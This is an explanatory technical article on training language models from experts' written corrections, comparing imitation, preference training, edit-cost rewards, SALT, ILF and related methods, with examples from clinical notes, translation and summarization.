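# Training language models on expert reviewers' written corrections

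## What a correction records and how models are trained on it

Specialists now spend part of their working day correcting text written by AI language models. Doctors revise visit notes that software has drafted from a recording of the consultation, editors rework machine-written prose, and researchers critique machine-written research plans. Each review produces a changed text, often with a comment on what was wrong and sometimes with a score. The practical question is whether these corrections can improve later drafts or whether experts have to repeat them for each one.

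A correction typed into a chat changes the answer in that chat but not the model, so the expert has to repeat it in later chats. Training on the correction changes the model itself, and so affects what it writes afterwards. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) sorts research on written feedback by whether the feedback has this lasting effect. Clinicians who edit AI-drafted notes make such repeated corrections. For *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 clinicians who used a commercial note-drafting tool. Several said that when they mention a possible diagnosis, "the AI writes it as if it's definitive", and they put the hedge back by hand. Guo and colleagues recommend, among other remedies, that such tools learn from a clinician's earlier edits.

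Expert corrections matter less where a computer can check the work. A program passes or fails its tests, and a developer can train a model on many thousands of these results without asking anyone. A research plan has no answer key, as *PaperGym* (2026) points out, and judging one takes expert review. The best test would be to carry out the plan, but that is slow and often impossible. However, *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) observes that researchers can often spot a plan's flaws before anyone starts. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) note in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* that prose also has nothing comparable to a unit test.

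Experts also have limited time. In the pilot for *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024), creative writers needed four to six minutes to edit one machine-written paragraph of about 200 words. Clinicians in simulations took a mean of 4.5 minutes per draft note, according to *For the record*, a review of automatic note-taking in dentistry and other healthcare. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained one model to write short stories and another to plan experiments. When the "expert" scored every attempt, the runs used on the order of 100,000 scored drafts. This was feasible because the expert was a stronger language model. At five minutes a draft, a person would need more than 8,000 hours to score that many, or about four years of full-time work.

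### The correction record

A correction record stores the result of one review, such as a specialist's review of a model's one-sentence summary of a clinical trial. It contains the task, the draft, the written comment, the revised text, any score, who reviewed the draft, and which model wrote it.

- **Draft:** "The trial proved that the drug prevents strokes."
- **Comment:** the trial measured blood pressure, not strokes.
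- **Revision:** "In the trial the drug lowered blood pressure; strokes were not measured."
- **Scores:** 3 out of 10 before the revision, 8 after.

*Bridging the Gap* (Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues, 2023), a survey of human feedback on machine-generated text, treats scores, rankings, written comments and corrected texts as separate formats. One careful review can produce all four, since correcting a draft implies that the corrected version ranks above it.

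Real datasets rarely include every part of a correction. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) uses only the context, the draft and the user's edited version. *Can AI writing be salvaged?* introduced the LAMP corpus, in which writers mark each faulty passage, label the fault (as cliché or purple prose, for example) and rewrite it. LAMP also has quality scores from before and after the edits, but no explanations in the writers' own words. HelpSteer3, a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, does include such explanations. Three to five paid annotators commented on each draft in 50 to 250 words, and a separate group revised it and summarized the changes (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). Not all the annotators were experts, since the project required relevant qualifications only for scientific and programming tasks.

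### Four jobs for a model

The model that wrote the sentence about strokes is the **generator**. A **critic** writes comments on a draft, as the specialist did when they said that the trial measured something else. An **editor model** rewrites a draft, with or without comments to guide it. A **judge** scores or ranks drafts; some judges output only a number, and others write out their reasoning first. Researchers call a judge a **reward model** when its scores are used to train a generator.

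One model can perform several roles. Ye and Benton started from a single model for both the generator and the judge. Wang and colleagues trained separate models to draft, comment and revise.

The example record yields at least seven items for these jobs:

| Training item | In the example | Use | What must be stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task to revision | Given the task, write the blood-pressure sentence | Generator | Task, revision, source material the generator received |
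| Revision preferred to draft | The blood-pressure sentence beats the stroke sentence | Generator or judge | Task, both texts, model version |
| Size of the edit as a cost | Nine word changes | Generator, usually by way of a judge that predicts the cost | Draft exactly as generated, final text, reviewer |
| Draft to comment | Given the stroke sentence, write the specialist's objection | Critic | Task, draft, comment, source material the reviewer saw |
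| Draft plus comment to revision | Given the sentence and the objection, write the correction | Editor model | Task, draft, comment, revision, source material |
| Draft to score | 3 for the draft; likewise 8 for the revision | Judge | Task, text, score, scale, reviewer |
| General rule for a prompt | "Report only outcomes that the trial measured." | Any of the four, without training | Comment, kind of task, reviewer |

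Misra and colleagues build their theory on the top three rows, in which a single edit provides a text to imitate, a preference and a cost. The cost is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the draft into the revision. The example's cost is nine if we count whole words and ignore capitals and punctuation, though Misra and colleagues count fragments of words. The cost measures the reviewer's labour, which is only a rough guide to how bad the draft was. A clinician who inserts "likely" before a diagnosis changes one word and may prevent a serious misreading, while one who turns paragraphs into bullet points changes a great deal without correcting any facts.

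One record can yield more training items for a judge than the table suggests. Chakrabarty and colleagues made four items from each LAMP record, turning 1,000 training records into 4,000 items. Two of the four give the judge both texts, once in each order, to pick the better one. The other two each give it a single text to score.

A score is still a poor substitute for the comment behind it, because different criticisms can produce the same score. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two critiques, one calling an answer redundant but correct and the other calling it compact but full of typos. Both might be scored 0.8. Similarly, a clumsy but accurate sentence could also get the 3 given in the earlier example.

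The last row generalizes beyond the record. The specialist commented on one trial, so somebody has to decide how widely the comment applies. "Report only outcomes that the trial measured" is a sensible reading, but the same correction also fits "Never write 'proved'", which would be a worse rule. One record isn't enough to choose between them, which is a reason to write rules from several. Ye and Benton had a strong model write grading guidelines from ten graded drafts at a time.

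### Fields that are easy to lose

Most editing software keeps the final text and perhaps the draft, but whether the record is safe to train on depends on three other fields.

The **source material** matters most, both what the generator received and what the reviewer saw. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) examined 30,000 patient encounters from a deployed note-drafting product. They estimate that more than 45% of the notes that clinicians edited contain at least one change that the model's input did not support. Those changes may still be correct, since the clinician may have seen a new lab result or talked to the patient after the recording stopped. But a generator that learns to reproduce them learns to state things it has no way of knowing. Similarly, in the stroke example, if the specialist had the full trial report and the generator had only a press release,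 the generator could only have guessed that "strokes were not measured", even though it is true. Unless the record includes both sets of documents, nobody can tell later whether a correction relied on information the generator lacked.

Stored sources also let a second reader look for what the reviewer missed. *For the record* notes that omissions may be especially hard to catch in a draft, since the reader has to notice something that isn't there.

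The **reviewer's identity** is necessary because reviewers differ widely. In the pilot study *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another. Some of this variation probably comes from worse drafts or stricter conventions in some specialties rather than from taste, since the median was 8.3% in family practice and 34.4% in otolaryngology (ear, nose and throat medicine). The vendor also supplied this measure for only 960 of 7,545 notes. Still, part of any verdict is reviewer-specific preference, which other competent reviewers of the same work would not share.

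It is hard to establish how much of what reviewers change is a matter of taste. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, an analysis of 200 encounters, found that edits most often concerned clinical facts such as orders (40.0%) and symptoms (30.3%), while 7.2% concerned language style. That suggests taste is the smaller share, at least in medicine, but it is hard to identify in individual edits. When Jeong and colleagues asked nurse practitioners to sort 25 edits into personal preferences and improvements that would hold generally, the three people looking at each edit all agreed on only 64% of them. Recording the reviewer's name with each correction at least makes it possible to compare reviewers' habits. Collecting several reviews of the same draft is better but more expensive.

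The **model version** identifies which model produced the faults in the record. The drafts in *Can AI writing be salvaged?* came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B, 2024 models that their makers have since replaced. Newer models will still have some of the faults that the writers marked but not others, and training a model to prefer a revision teaches it little if no current model would write the original draft. Drafts also change within a single training run, which is why Ye and Benton kept collecting new expert verdicts as training went on.

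The collection should also include drafts that the reviewer left unchanged, which Misra and colleagues count as edits of size zero. In the pilot study, physicians changed nothing in 14.9% of the notes with a measurement. A reviewer may leave a draft unchanged because they approve of it or because they are too busy to read it, and recording whether they read it would help to distinguish the two.

### Three kinds of training

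**Supervised fine-tuning** trains a model further by adjusting its weights so that, given an input, each word of a target text becomes more probable. A generator learns to produce the revision when given the task, and a critic learns to produce the comment. The method treats the target as correct. In the example the revision scored 8, so fine-tuning on it teaches the generator to write sentences that would score 8, including anything the specialist disliked but had no time to fix.

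**Preference training** uses preference pairs, each made up of two texts for the same task with one marked as better. It makes the better text more probable relative to the worse one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the generator directly on the pairs, while older methods first train a reward model on them. The revision must be better than the draft but doesn't have to be good, and Misra and colleagues recommend preference training when users only partly fix a draft.

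In ordinary training from human preferences, annotators compare two answers written by a model, and the training data records only which one they preferred. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this gives roughly one bit of information per attempt. Without the annotators' reasons, the model has to infer from many such choices whether the rejected answers were false, vague or merely too long. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) was an early attempt to train on the written reasons instead. A pair from a correction record doesn't include reasons either, but its two texts usually share most of their content and differ where the reviewer made changes, which narrows down what the objection could have been.

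**Reinforcement learning** has the model produce its own attempts and trains it towards those that score higher, so it can reach a good answer that no reviewer wrote. Every new attempt needs a score, but the 3 and the 8 in the record apply only to two existing sentences. Developers who can't ask the expert to score thousands of attempts train a judge on the stored records to do it instead. This works as long as the judge and the expert agree. Past a certain point, the judge's score keeps rising while quality by the expert's standard falls, which researchers call over-optimization.

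## Training the generator on the corrected text

A draft and its revision are enough to train a generator, even if the reviewer left no comment or score. A developer can train the model to write the revision (imitation), to favour the revision over the draft (preference training), or to produce drafts that reviewers will change less. Misra and colleagues analysed all three methods mathematically and ran experiments on the first two.

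### The objectives

Here $x$ is the task and the source material the generator received, $y$ is the draft, $y'$ is the revision, and $\operatorname{avg}$ is the average over all the stored records. The generator in training is $\pi$, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it writes $y$ when given $x$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model that wrote the drafts, and it stays fixed.

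Imitation is supervised fine-tuning on the revisions. It looks for the generator that maximizes

$$\ell_{\text{SUP}} = \operatorname{avg}\,\log \pi(y' \mid x).$$

This formula doesn't include the draft $y$ as input, so a generator trained this way can't rely on copying the draft, as an editor model can. But the formula also gives every word of the revision equal weight, whether the reviewer chose that word or left it unchanged from the draft.

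Preference training uses both texts. For any text $z$, let $r(z) = \log \pi(z \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid x)$, which measures how much more probable the text has become since training began, with zero meaning no change. The DPO version maximizes

$$\ell_{\text{PREF}} = \operatorname{avg}\,\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,[r(y') - r(y)]\bigr).$$

The function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$ is positive, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the generator closer to the reference model.

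In the trial summary from the previous section, suppose training has raised the log-probability of the blood-pressure sentence by 2 and lowered that of the stroke sentence by 1. The bracket then equals $2 - (-1) = 3$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss for this pair is $-\ln \sigma(0.1 \times 3)$, about 0.55. Before training, both changes were zero and the loss was $\ln 2$, about 0.69, so the generator has improved by this measure.

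However, DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two changes, so it would also be 0.55 if the log-probabilities had changed by −2 and −5. The gap is still 3, but the correct sentence is now about seven times less probable. Imitation can also train on a draft that the reviewer left unchanged, while DPO can't, because the bracket is always zero when $y'$ equals $y$.

Training on cost starts from the edit distance $d(y, y')$. The developer first fits a model that predicts the cost of a draft. Among the candidate predictors $f$, the best one, called $\hat f$, has the smallest squared error:

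$$\operatorname{avg}\,\bigl[f(x, y) - d(y, y')\bigr]^2.$$

Reinforcement learning then trains the generator to minimize

$$\operatorname{avg}\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[\bar f(x, z) + \beta\, r(z)\bigr].$$

Here $z$ is a new draft that the generator writes for task $x$, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over such drafts, and the second term penalizes drift from the reference model. $\bar f$ is a cautious version of $\hat f$. Many predictors fit the stored edits about equally well, and for each draft $\bar f$ takes the highest cost that any of them predicts. This guards against over-optimization, since the generator could otherwise learn to favor drafts whose cost $\hat f$ underestimates. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that computing $\bar f$ is impractical for language models. They left cost training out of their experiments, so their case for it is purely theoretical.

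### Partial and complete edits

Reviewers often fix the worst faults and leave the rest, and how much that matters depends on the training objective. Misra and colleagues measure a generator against an ideal one, $\pi_\star$, which multiplies the reference model's probability for each draft by $e^{-c(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. Here $c(x,y)$ is the average edit cost of draft $y$ for prompt $x$. This shifts probability from texts that reviewers would rewrite to texts they would hardly change.

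Suppose a reviewer, given any draft, has at least a probability $\gamma$ of producing the best possible text. Then the revisions' overall distance from the ideal is at most $1-\gamma$ times that of the drafts. After one edit, at most a tenth of the original distance remains if $\gamma = 0.9$, but as much as nine tenths may remain if $\gamma = 0.1$. A generator that imitates the revisions stays at that remaining distance, and training it on more edits of the original model's drafts won't bring it closer. Edits of the retrained model's drafts could. In a procedure from the paper's appendix, the reviewer edits those new drafts, the developer trains on the edits, and the cycle repeats, so that each round shrinks the distance again. Misra and colleagues proved a guarantee for this procedure but didn't test it.

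Their guarantee for preference training has no such leftover error, and it requires only that the revision be better than the draft. Preference training does need coverage, which means the stored pairs have to include the kinds of text the generator might write during training. Otherwise, the data provides no ranking for those texts. Learning the cost is most attractive when the cost function is simple, such as a fixed penalty for each missing heading, and when the reference model already writes near-ideal texts occasionally.

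The guarantees for imitation and preference training rest on an assumption about reviewers that Misra and colleagues call the balance equation:

$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi_\star(y' \mid x)}{\pi_\star(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $q(y' \mid x, y)$ is the probability that the reviewer turns draft $y$ into $y'$. If the ideal generator would write the blood-pressure sentence nine times as often as the stroke sentence, the specialist must turn "strokes" into "blood pressure" nine times as often as the reverse. When the equation holds, the probability of which of two texts is the revision and which is the draft depends only on the difference between their expected edit costs. This matches the model of human choice behind DPO, so it justifies using DPO on edits, where a person wrote one of the two texts, as well as on pairs that a model wrote.

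Real reviewers will violate the equation in several ways, some of them probably harmless. For example, a specialist who never turns a true sentence into a false one makes the left side infinite, but the preference still points the right way. Unequal effort is more worrying, because deleting a sentence takes a keystroke, while adding a missing one takes thought and perhaps a look at the patient's chart. A reviewer who cuts readily and seldom adds will turn long notes into short ones far more often than the reverse, even when the longer note is better, and preference training on those edits would teach the generator to write shorter notes. The equation also assumes that an edit depends only on $x$ and $y$, but the clinicians in Jeong and colleagues' data often added facts that the generator had no access to.

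In an older approach that requires less of the reviewer, a system learns from corrections that are only slightly better than its own output. Shivaswamy and Joachims proposed this for systems such as search engines in *Coactive Learning*, and Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024) extended it to text generators in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*. They describe an edit by $\alpha$, the share of the gap between the draft and the best possible text that the revision closes. The specialist's revision moved the score from 3 to 8, so if the best possible sentence would score 10, $\alpha$ is 5/7, or about 0.71. Their upper bound on the average shortfall of the model's drafts is proportional to $1/\alpha$, so edits that close half as much of the gap double the bound. The model can still improve with such edits because it keeps receiving corrections to its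 newer drafts.

Tucker and colleagues tested this with simulated edits from a language model trained to act as the expert. In one condition, the expert rewrote only the last five tokens (word fragments) of each summary, and the generator still improved. GPT-4 preferred the summaries of a generator trained on minimal improvements to those of the untrained model in 67% of comparisons, compared with 56% for a generator trained on choices between two of its own outputs. In a smaller experiment on film reviews, training still worked when about 40% of the revisions were worse than the drafts.

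That last result is encouraging, but it covers only mild mistakes with no consistent slant, because Tucker and colleagues created each bad revision by picking the best of the candidates that scored below the draft. A reviewer who always trims too much introduces errors that don't average out.

### Imitation and preference in a simulated test

Misra and colleagues compared the methods on two tasks, summarizing articles and writing emails based on them. The generator, Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B model, wrote 20,000 summaries and 10,000 emails. The articles came from four kinds of source, each with a list of style preferences such as "bullet points, parallel structure, brief". A larger model, Qwen 3 32B, acted as the reviewer and edited the drafts to fit the list. The generator received neither the lists nor the name of the source, so it had to infer from the article which preferences applied.

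Misra and colleagues collected edits from two versions of the reviewer. The "strong" user applied every preference on the list, and the "weak" user applied a random selection each time. After training, each generator wrote 200 new texts, and the strong user reviewed all of them. The weak columns below show whether a generator can learn the whole list from partial fixes. The figures are edits per word of the draft, averaged over three runs, and lower is better. They can exceed 1 because the revision can be longer than the draft.

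| Training method | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Combined loss | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Selection at test time | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Imitation performed as the theory predicts. On summaries, it reduced the cost by more than 40% when the edits were complete but barely changed it when they were partial. DPO beat imitation on partial edits in both tasks, which is also consistent with the theory.

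The theory doesn't explain why DPO on complete edits made the summaries worse than no training at all. One likely contributor is that generators trained with DPO or the combined loss tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, even after a search over training settings. For every method, Misra and colleagues cut off any output once it had repeated itself for 200 characters. The table shows costs after this truncation, so DPO might have looked even worse without it.

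The combined loss adds the two objectives, $\ell_{\text{PREF}} + \lambda\,\ell_{\text{SUP}}$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight on imitation. It performed best by a wide margin on summaries. On emails, it tied with DPO when the edits were complete, but with partial edits it was no better than the untrained model, while DPO reached 0.34. Misra and colleagues suspect that a poor choice of $\lambda$ caused the weaker email results. They chose settings by the probability each generator assigned to 200 held-out revisions, which may not predict how much a reviewer would later have to change. If that is the cause, a developer would do better to choose settings using a small batch of fresh reviews.

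The method in the last row does not commit to one generator in advance. Misra and colleagues kept the imitation, DPO and combined generators and chose among them for each new task. They took each generator's average edit cost so far, subtracted an allowance that is larger for generators that have been used less, and picked the generator with the lowest result. This method never came first in any column, because some drafts go to the weaker generators before there are enough edits to identify them. But it was never far behind. Its largest gap to the best method was 0.16, against 0.58 for imitation and 0.87 for DPO. The combined loss alone also had a largest gap of 0.16, so choosing among generators helped very little here.

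Misra and colleagues then replaced the reviewer with another model, Llama 3.3 70B, without retraining anything. The pattern mostly held. The combined loss reached 0.18 and 0.26 on summaries, compared with about 0.85 for the untrained model. On emails, it now did better than DPO after complete edits (0.24 against 0.30) but still did worse after partial ones (0.40 against 0.30). Because this test changed the editor more than the preferences behind the edits, it provides little evidence about a new reviewer who wants something different.

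I think these results are moderate evidence about how the training methods compare, but much weaker evidence about how they would perform with expert reviewers. The hidden preferences were all about style, the reviewer was a language model, and the only measure of success was edit cost.

### Why preference training needs imitation

*Rethinking DPO* offers a plausible account of what goes wrong.

The loss on a pair can keep falling as the draft's probability approaches zero, whatever happens to the revision's probability. Logarithms are also steep near zero, so the draft comes to dominate training. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that if both texts lose probability, other outputs must gain it, including kinds of text that are absent from the data. Endless repetition could be one of them, though Misra and colleagues didn't trace its cause.

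Translation provides evidence from human editors, who routinely correct machine translations before publication. Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024), in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, trained a translation model on 7,000 English-to-German and about 9,300 English-to-Russian machine translations that human editors had reviewed. The editors had left about 6% of the German translations and 57% of the Russian ones unchanged. The researchers used a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the preferred and rejected translations instead of widening it without limit.

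In Russian, the untrained model did badly, often translating its instructions instead of the source text, and scored 65 on an automatic quality scale. Preference training alone raised the score to 73, imitation alone to 94, and imitation followed by a combined loss to 95. In German, where the model was already competent, all the trained versions scored between 97 and 98. Berger and colleagues explain that preference training reorders the texts a model might write by probability. If the draft and the revision are both very improbable, the revision can become more probable than the draft while both remain very improbable. Imitation first makes the revision a plausible output, and preference training can then steer the model away from the draft's mistakes.

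### SALT: learning word by word

DPO treats each text as a unit, but a reviewer usually changes only a few words. *Improving Summarization with Human Edits* (Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj, 2023) introduced SALT, an earlier method that works on individual words. It lines up the draft and the revision with an algorithm that biologists use to compare protein sequences, then sorts the words into kept, added and deleted.

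In an example from the SALT paper, a doctor changes "patient takes one aspirin daily" to "patient doesn't want to take aspirin". SALT raises the probability of the kept words "patient" and "aspirin" and the added words "doesn't", "want", "to" and "take", and lowers the probability of the deleted words "takes", "one" and "daily". If the model gives a word probability $p$ at its place in the text, the loss is $-\log p$ for a kept or added word and $-\log(1-p)$ for a deleted one. A deleted word adds 2.3 to the loss if the model still gives it probability 0.9, but only 0.1 if its probability is 0.1, so the penalty shrinks as the model stops making the mistake.

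Doctors and scribes made the edits during real clinical work, without special instructions. They were correcting machine-written summaries of patient visits in software from the company Abridge. The small training set contained 70 notes from seven physicians, which yielded 1,279 short passages. Reviewers had changed only about 6% of the tokens.

With T5-small, SALT matched the clinicians' edited text slightly better than imitation did. Word overlap rose from 57.8 to 58.4 and overlap in medical concepts from 61.0 to 62.1, but both differences are within the reported margins of error. Mixing in some of the model's original training data, and treating the human-written summaries there as edits, raised the scores more, to 60.4 and 63.4. It also kept the model from getting worse at its original task, as it had when trained by imitation on the new edits alone. With T5-large, SALT had no clear advantage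 over imitation, although that test used edits of the smaller model's drafts.

Yao and colleagues also compared SALT with DPO on GPT-2, a 2019 model. SALT scored 0.394 on word overlap, imitation 0.381 and DPO at most 0.379. They argue that DPO penalizes the whole draft even though most of its words also appear in the revision. This applies only after the first change, because the words before it contribute equally to both texts and cancel out. Later shared words follow different text and no longer cancel, so DPO can lower the probability of wording that the reviewer accepted.

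SALT has a similar weakness. If a reviewer moves a sentence, the alignment can record the move as a deletion and an insertion, and SALT then penalizes a sentence the reviewer approved. Yao and colleagues warn that complex edits can mislead the alignment, and that an edit may reflect personal preference rather than an error. The human evaluation was also limited. Privacy rules kept people from rating the summaries of the users' visits, so two medical students ranked the models' summaries of just 25 conversation excerpts from a different dataset.

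### Edits to an older model's drafts

Later work has applied edit-based training to much larger models, but the stored corrections may be worse than what these models write unaided. Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026) faced this problem at Amazon in *StalePO*, where they wanted to improve a newer 120-billion-parameter model using translators' corrections to the output of older translation systems. Those corrections stayed close to the old drafts. In the Hindi data, 55% were nearer to the old system's output than to the new model's, and 24% were nearer to the new model's. The corrections were still useful on a few points, mainly style, where the new model fell short.

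Dhaipule and colleagues measured the share of Hindi translations that passed seven quality checks, as judged by a language model. Training the generator to imitate 24,000 corrections raised this share by 1.8 percentage points, while DPO lowered it by 0.4, which is within the noise. Their method, StalePO, raised it by 14.9 points. StalePO makes both the old draft and its correction less probable, but reduces the draft's probability more. It also penalizes the generator if the generator's own original translation becomes less probable, and limits how far the model's predictions can shift at each word. Without the limit on shifts, the gain was 7.4 points.

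Professional translators checked 2,000 of the Hindi segments and found a gain of 13.8 points, so the improvement isn't just an artefact of the automated judge. However, the share passing the accuracy check fell by 3.5 points in the human evaluation. For Turkish, where nobody had filtered the corrections for style, the gain was 4.6 points, measured only by the automated judge.

This method suits old corrections but would be a poor choice for fresh, thorough ones. Dhaipule and colleagues themselves recommend imitation when the revision is better than the model's own output. A developer with expert edits should therefore compare a sample of them with the current model's drafts before choosing a training objective.

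### Small edits and tired reviewers

The obvious objection to edit distance is that a small edit can mean a tired reviewer and not a good draft.

The damage depends on the training method. The record has no effect under DPO, because the draft and the corrected text are identical. Imitation teaches the generator to reproduce its own draft, including any mistakes the doctor missed. Reinforcement learning against a predictor of edits does the most harm, because the predictor learns that drafts of this kind need no changes and the generator is then trained to produce more of them. This process would encourage the errors that reviewers overlook most easily, such as omissions.

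Misra and colleagues' theory doesn't correct for inattentive reviewers, because it defines the ideal generator as the one with the lowest expected edit cost. If reviewers habitually skim long notes and so edit them less, long notes count as ideal. The simulated reviewers in their experiments don't get tired, and none of the experiments above compared attentive reviewers with inattentive ones, so the size of the problem is unknown.

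The StalePO experiments show that a smaller edit distance doesn't always mean higher quality. Of all the versions that Dhaipule and colleagues trained, the imitation model produced translations closest to the translators' stored corrections, but its results on the quality checks barely improved. StalePO's translations were further from the corrections than the untrained model's, yet they passed the checks most often. This evidence is indirect because the experiments measured distance to an old correction, not the work of editing the new translation.

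Dividing the number of changes by the length of the draft, as Misra and colleagues do in their evaluation, adds another loophole. The stroke sentence has eight words and needed nine changes, or about 1.1 changes per word. If the generator adds 40 words of harmless padding that the reviewer doesn't bother to delete, the rate drops to 0.19, even though the false claim is still there and just as noticeable.

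A developer can check for these problems by asking a second expert to score a sample of drafts without seeing the edits. If lightly edited drafts don't score higher than heavily edited ones, edit distance isn't measuring quality. It would also help to compare each reviewer's edits only with that reviewer's other edits, because physicians differ widely in how much they change. A hospital may still want to reduce its doctors' editing work for its own sake, provided it measures note quality separately.

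## Training the generator on the written comments

Reviewers often explain what is wrong with a draft without rewriting it. Their comments can't serve as target texts, because a generator trained to reproduce "the trial measured blood pressure, not strokes" would answer a request for a summary with an objection. The developer has to convert each comment into something the generator can learn from. For example, a model can write the revision that the comment calls for, or the developer can use the comment to work out which words of the draft should become less probable.

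### Imitating the revision that a comment asks for

Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, called their method imitation learning from language feedback (ILF). One round has five steps:

1. The generator writes a draft for each task.
2. A person comments on the draft.
3. An editor model receives the task, the draft and the comment, and writes one or more revisions.
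4. A filter selects a good revision.
5. Supervised fine-tuning trains the generator to write that revision when given the task alone.

The last step is the imitation training described in the previous section, except that a model wrote the revision. The generator's training data doesn't include the comment, so the generator learns only the parts of the comment that the revision reflects.

For their larger experiment, Chen and colleagues paid experienced annotators to comment on summaries of 5,000 Reddit posts. Each comment addressed the summary's most important shortcoming. An early instruction-following version of GPT-3 had written the summaries. It then wrote five revisions of each and picked the best by answering questions such as whether the revision incorporated the comment. Human raters preferred its choice to a random revision only 56% of the time, while choosing the longest revision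 would have raised that to 65%.

Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on the chosen revisions. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 31.3% of comparisons. The figure was 28.9% when GPT-3 was fine-tuned on the annotators' own summaries and 27.3% when it was fine-tuned on the original drafts, which involved no comments. The comments and the filter together therefore added about four percentage points, with a margin of error of 1.7 points on each figure. Generating 64 summaries and selecting one with a judge trained on the annotators' preferences raised the result to 50.8%, level with the human writers. Much of that improvement came from the judge, since using it to select from the summaries of the model that wrote the drafts also gave better results than fine-tuning alone.

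The code experiment was smaller but gave a larger gain. The generator was CodeGen-Mono, a 6.1-billion-parameter model, and the tasks were beginners' Python exercises. Paid annotators commented on and corrected programs that failed their tests, which took 27 minutes per program on average. Chen and colleagues trained an editor model on 44 of these commented and corrected programs. Given the comments for another 128 exercises, the editor produced working programs for 78 of them, and the team then trained the generator on those programs.

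| Training data for the generator | Programs that passed all tests |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| The benchmark's own solutions | 22% |
| Programs revised from a language model's comments | 19–25% |
| The annotators' corrected programs | 33% |
| Programs revised from the annotators' comments (ILF) | 36% |

The test covered only 100 exercises, so the lead over the annotators' own corrections may be chance. The benchmark's solutions probably did badly as training data because their style was less familiar to the generator, whereas the revisions stayed close to its own code. The editor model used the comments. Before it was trained, at least one of ten revisions passed the tests in 13.8% of cases when it was given the right comment, and in 4.0% when it was given a comment about another program.

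GPT-3 and CodeGen are now obsolete, and later experiments use open models such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B as generators. The specially trained editor is mostly unnecessary too, since a general-purpose model can often revise an output when prompted with the comment. Researchers have also largely replaced the human commenters with language models, which makes the later results harder to apply to expert review.

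### Asking for a text that would earn praise

ILF throws the comment away before the generator trains. Luo and colleagues keep it and need no revision. They place the comment $c$ in front of the task $x$ and train the generator to produce the draft $y$ that received it, maximizing

$$\operatorname{avg}\,\log \pi(y \mid x, c).$$

For the stroke record, this means the generator learns to write the false sentence when the prompt includes the specialist's objection. Other records contain praise, and from those it learns what kind of text reviewers praise. When the generator is in use, the prompt includes praise such as "accurate and clear", and the generator writes a text to match.

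With enough data, the trained generator approaches

$$\pi(y \mid x, c) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; p(c \mid x, y),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model and $p(c \mid x, y)$ is the probability that the reviewer would write comment $c$ about draft $y$. Suppose the original model writes the stroke sentence 90% of the time and the blood-pressure sentence 10% of the time. The specialist calls the blood-pressure sentence accurate 90% of the time and, through carelessness, the stroke sentence 5% of the time. If the prompt asks for an accurate sentence, the probability of the blood-pressure sentence is $0.09/(0.09 + 0.045)$, or two thirds. A less careful reviewer would raise it by less.

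Luo and colleagues follow this offline stage with an online one. The generator writes new drafts with praise in the prompt, and the reviewer comments on them. Training then pairs each draft with the comment it received, so if a draft meant to earn praise is criticized instead, it becomes an example of what earns criticism.

In the experiments, the reviewer was GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, which gave both comments and scores. The offline stage raised the average accuracy of the generator, Qwen2.5-7B, on five mathematics benchmarks from 27.0% to 28.8%, less than the 30.4% from fine-tuning on correct answers alone. The online stage raised it to 38.7%. GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning that compares the scores of several attempts at the same task, reached 38.4% using GPT-5-nano's scores.

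Training on the comments worked about as well as training on scores from the same reviewer. Luo and colleagues chose mathematics because training on scores works especially well there, so this result may understate how much comments could help with essays or research plans. The method also used an answer key to select problems for the offline stage, keeping only those that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong.

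### Reinforcement learning with text feedback

Song and colleagues use both comments and scores. For each task, the generator writes several drafts $y_i$, a larger model comments on each, and the generator writes a revision $y'_i$ with the comment in its prompt. Every draft and revision gets a score $s$. Training then changes the probability of each revision given the task alone, in proportion to the weight

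$$w_i = s(y'_i) - \operatorname{mean}_j\, s(y_j).$$

A revision that scores above the average first draft becomes more probable, and one that scores below it becomes less probable.

Each revision's weight is its score minus the average score of the drafts. If one of four drafts is correct and all four revisions are, each revision gets a weight of 0.75. Standard methods would subtract the average score of the revisions instead, making every weight zero, so the generator would learn nothing from the four correct revisions. ILF in effect gives correct revisions a weight of 1 and ignores the rest, and this did worse in Song and colleagues' comparison.

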